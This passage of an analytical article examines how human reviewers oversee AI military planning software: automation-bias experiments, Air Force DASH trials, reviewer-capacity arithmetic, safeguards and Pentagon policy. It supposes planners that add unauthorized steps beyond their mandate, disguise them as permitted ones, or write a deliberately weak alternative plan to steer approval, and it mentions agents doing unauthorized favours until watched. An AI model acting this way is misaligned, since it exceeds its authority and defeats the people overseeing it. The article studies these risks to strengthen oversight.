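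Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the researchers counted everyone who kept their answer as rejecting the advice. Judging by the number of trials, they also seem to have included cases in which the AI had only confirmed a correct answer. Distrust can still be deadly. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

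The experiment may understate the problem for planning. Every cadet gave an answer before seeing any advice, whereas an officer who opens a machine-made draft sees the recommendation first. The design also could not detect errors of omission, which are the more likely mistake with off-mandate steps. An officer may overlook the insurers because nothing on the screen flags them.

Cadets changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) than when told it was still in testing (4.6%). That is sensible if the testing covered the question at hand, but a planner that has passed many tests on fuel and routes might get the same trust on questions of authority, which those tests never covered.

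### What "viable" meant in DASH 3

In September 2025, the US Air Force tested planning software from six companies and one of its own teams in an experiment called DASH 3, with personnel from the United States, Britain and Canada. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the software produced courses of action in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Of the best tool's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made.

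The gap partly reflects the test conditions. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program behind the experiment, said the company with the 97% score had reformatted all the data for its software. The human planners were deliberately put under stress while working on unfamiliar problems, and one had only two years' training. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

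According to Henley, the software considered risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Her article does not explain how evaluators scored viability, and it does not mention authority. Authority may seldom have come up, because the problems, such as planning an airstrike or protecting a drifting Navy ship, called mainly for military measures. A plan that includes a boycott could be viable in every respect Henley lists, so evaluators need to score authority separately.

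A high viability score could even make unauthorized steps harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. An officer who has to read every plan closely when half of them fail may stop doing so when nearly all of them work.

### How many plans a legal adviser can read

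Planning software can also produce far more options than anyone can read. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that in DASH 2, an earlier experiment in the series, staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, though not all of the machine plans would have worked. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At two minutes per solution, one person would need more than 200 hours to read one vendor's output.

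Longer plans take longer to check. Suppose a legal adviser spends 20 seconds on each step of a 60-step plan, or 20 minutes per plan. In eight hours without a break, she can read 24 plans. A planner that writes one a minute produces 480 in that time, so she can read only 5% of them.

If ten of the 480 plans contain an off-mandate step and she chooses her 24 at random, the chance that she reads none of the ten is about

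(1 − 0.05)¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

On average, 9.5 of the ten go unread. She could cover more plans by reading only 15 random steps in each, but if a plan has three off-mandate steps, she would miss all three with probability

(45/60) × (44/59) × (43/58) ≈ 0.41

Software can help by clearing the steps that match a list of permitted ones. If it clears 50 of the 60 steps in each plan, the reviewer has ten left to read and can check 144 plans in eight hours. That is still only 30% of the plans the assistant produces, and the software may have cleared an unauthorized step disguised as a permitted one.

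Most drafts are never adopted, so the adviser does not have to read them all. She should read in full the few plans that the admiral might approve, and use a random sample of the rest only to estimate how often the planner includes unauthorized measures.

Even one full reading may take too long in a crisis. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion, describes a commander with 90 seconds to authorize a strike and a legal officer with 30 seconds to advise. The legal officer would have half a second per step to review a sixty-step plan. With so little time, the staff has to settle the permitted measures in advance and hold back everything else.

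### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Four safeguards address different parts of this problem. The evidence for each is indirect, because the available experiments tested people on other tasks or tested software agents.

#### Sending steps to the office with the authority

The staff can send every economic, informational or social step to the office with authority over it, such as the treasury for financial pressure, because that office knows whether the step is authorized. The nearest evidence is the small trial in which software agents stopped doing unauthorized favors once a reviewer was available.

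The rule should also cover any other step not on the permitted list, such as a diplomatic message that bypasses the foreign ministry. Social measures often have no responsible ministry, so the staff needs to name an office for them in advance. If the treasury takes two days to reply, an impatient officer may relabel the step or treat silence as consent, so the rule should state that an unanswered request counts as refused.

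#### Requiring a rival plan

The staff could refuse to send the admiral a plan with a questionable step unless the best plan without that step goes with it. The planner then could not hide the authorized alternative by leaving it out. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias make users engage critically with the software's output and verify it independently. A rival plan should encourage both, although the review does not show that having one would expose unauthorized steps.

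A planner that favors the insurance step could deliberately write a weak alternative plan. An officer or a model from another developer should therefore write the alternative, and the same simulation should score both plans.

#### Reviewing the options before the planner ranks them

As with software checks, the legal adviser could check authority before anyone sees the planner's ranking, reading the step records in random order. Officers could also write down their own preferred approach before opening the draft. The cadets similarly answered before seeing the advice, but Kahn and colleagues had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unknown how much answering first protected the cadets. The procedure also does not address options the planner omitted.

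#### Keeping records for a later inquiry

Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend logs, readable traces of the software's reasoning and a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI targeting or recommendations for lethal force. The Cove's article proposes recording, after each AI-recommended strike, the model, its stated confidence and the evidence people used to verify the target. For an AI planner, the record should also include the rejected options, the order in which the screen displayed them and the time each reviewer spent on the plan, so that an inquiry could discover, for example, that an adviser approved 60 steps in 30 seconds.

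Records cannot stop a step that has already gone ahead. They may make reviewers more careful, but they could also encourage people to complete checks just to protect themselves.

#### Making the safeguards work

Human review depends on trained people. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, recommends qualifying operators, certifying units regularly and giving each unit an officer who reports AI incidents. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Officials also told a congressional watchdog that AI projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines, as Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

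The staff can test these procedures the same way they can test a reviewing model, by inserting off-mandate steps into plans, if they randomly assign human reviewers to different safeguards. If reviewers who see unranked options catch 16 of 20 inserted steps and those who see the ranking catch 10, the staff has some evidence for continuing to withhold the ranking, though the gap could still be due to chance.

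### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

Experts disagree about whether the directive applies to planning software. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read it as covering weapons but not systems that analyze intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. Annett and Giordano describe it more broadly, as requiring human involvement whenever AI-based systems take part in an operational engagement. The narrower reading fits the directive's title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definition so that target-selection software counts as part of a weapon. Even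 the changed definition would not cover planning software that recommends pressure on insurers.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI in national security work to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it holds commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 2026 to update Directive 3000.09 so that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities." The Pentagon does not appear to have published the update by early December. A separate policy on governing AI in national security systems was due in the same period.

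The memorandum's phrase "operational authorities" could become a basis for checking a planner's mandate, but the memorandum does not require anyone to trace each step of a machine-made plan to an authority that permits it. Ordinary law and orders still bind the officer who approves the plan, so the officer may not approve an unauthorized boycott just because software suggested it. Congress has also considered new rules, but those that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes concern lethal decisions.

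Australia's defense AI policy of March 2026 covers AI in general and requires lawful use, values-based principles and controls proportionate to risk. According to The Cove's article, Australia has not yet turned these principles into a standard for commanders who receive AI recommendations. The article suggests repeating the legal review of decision-support software when its developer updates, retrains or replaces the model. Repeating the review would suit AI planning assistants, because a new model may overstep its authority in ways the old one did not.

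The article also warns that Australian commanders who use an ally's tool effectively follow whatever standard the ally built into it. One of its five draft questions for legal officers is whether Australian rules authorize the strike, regardless of the partner's standard. The same question applies to every step that a shared planner generates.

### Critics and defenders of machine-made plans

Critics believe that human approval is becoming less meaningful. Annett and Giordano describe a shift toward humans supervising choices that software has already filtered. Over time, people question a fast and consistent system less, and may come to give its reasoning as much weight as independent analysis. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, caution against even the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human decisions. Witnesses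 also warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

The best-known example is disputed. Press reports said Israeli personnel approved targets from an AI system called Lavender after considering them for about 20 seconds. The Israeli military rejects that account, and Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on how little time operators had was probably wrong.

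Defenders reply that critics compare the software with an ideal staff, while real staffs are slow and make mistakes. More than half of the human plans in DASH 3 were not viable. Kahn and colleagues note that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched with 20 people a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. They also say their experiment suggests that training can reduce automation bias, though they did not test whether training caused the cadets' lower error rate. Participants in DASH 3 did not describe themselves as passive. One lieutenant called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and treated them as a starting point.

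Defenders of planning software have good evidence that it can speed up planning and some evidence that it can reduce tactical errors, but neither benefit means that a plan stays within its mandate. The smaller targeting cell also has about 2,000 fewer people who might notice a strange step and ask who approved it.

Thorough review depends largely on how commanders use the time that planning software saves. In DASH 3 the software saved about 18 minutes per plan, nearly the 20 minutes that the legal adviser needs to review a sixty-step draft. If the admiral gives her that time, the staff finishes about as quickly as it did without the software, and someone has checked whether each step was authorized. If he instead requests another 18 plans, she falls six hours further behind.
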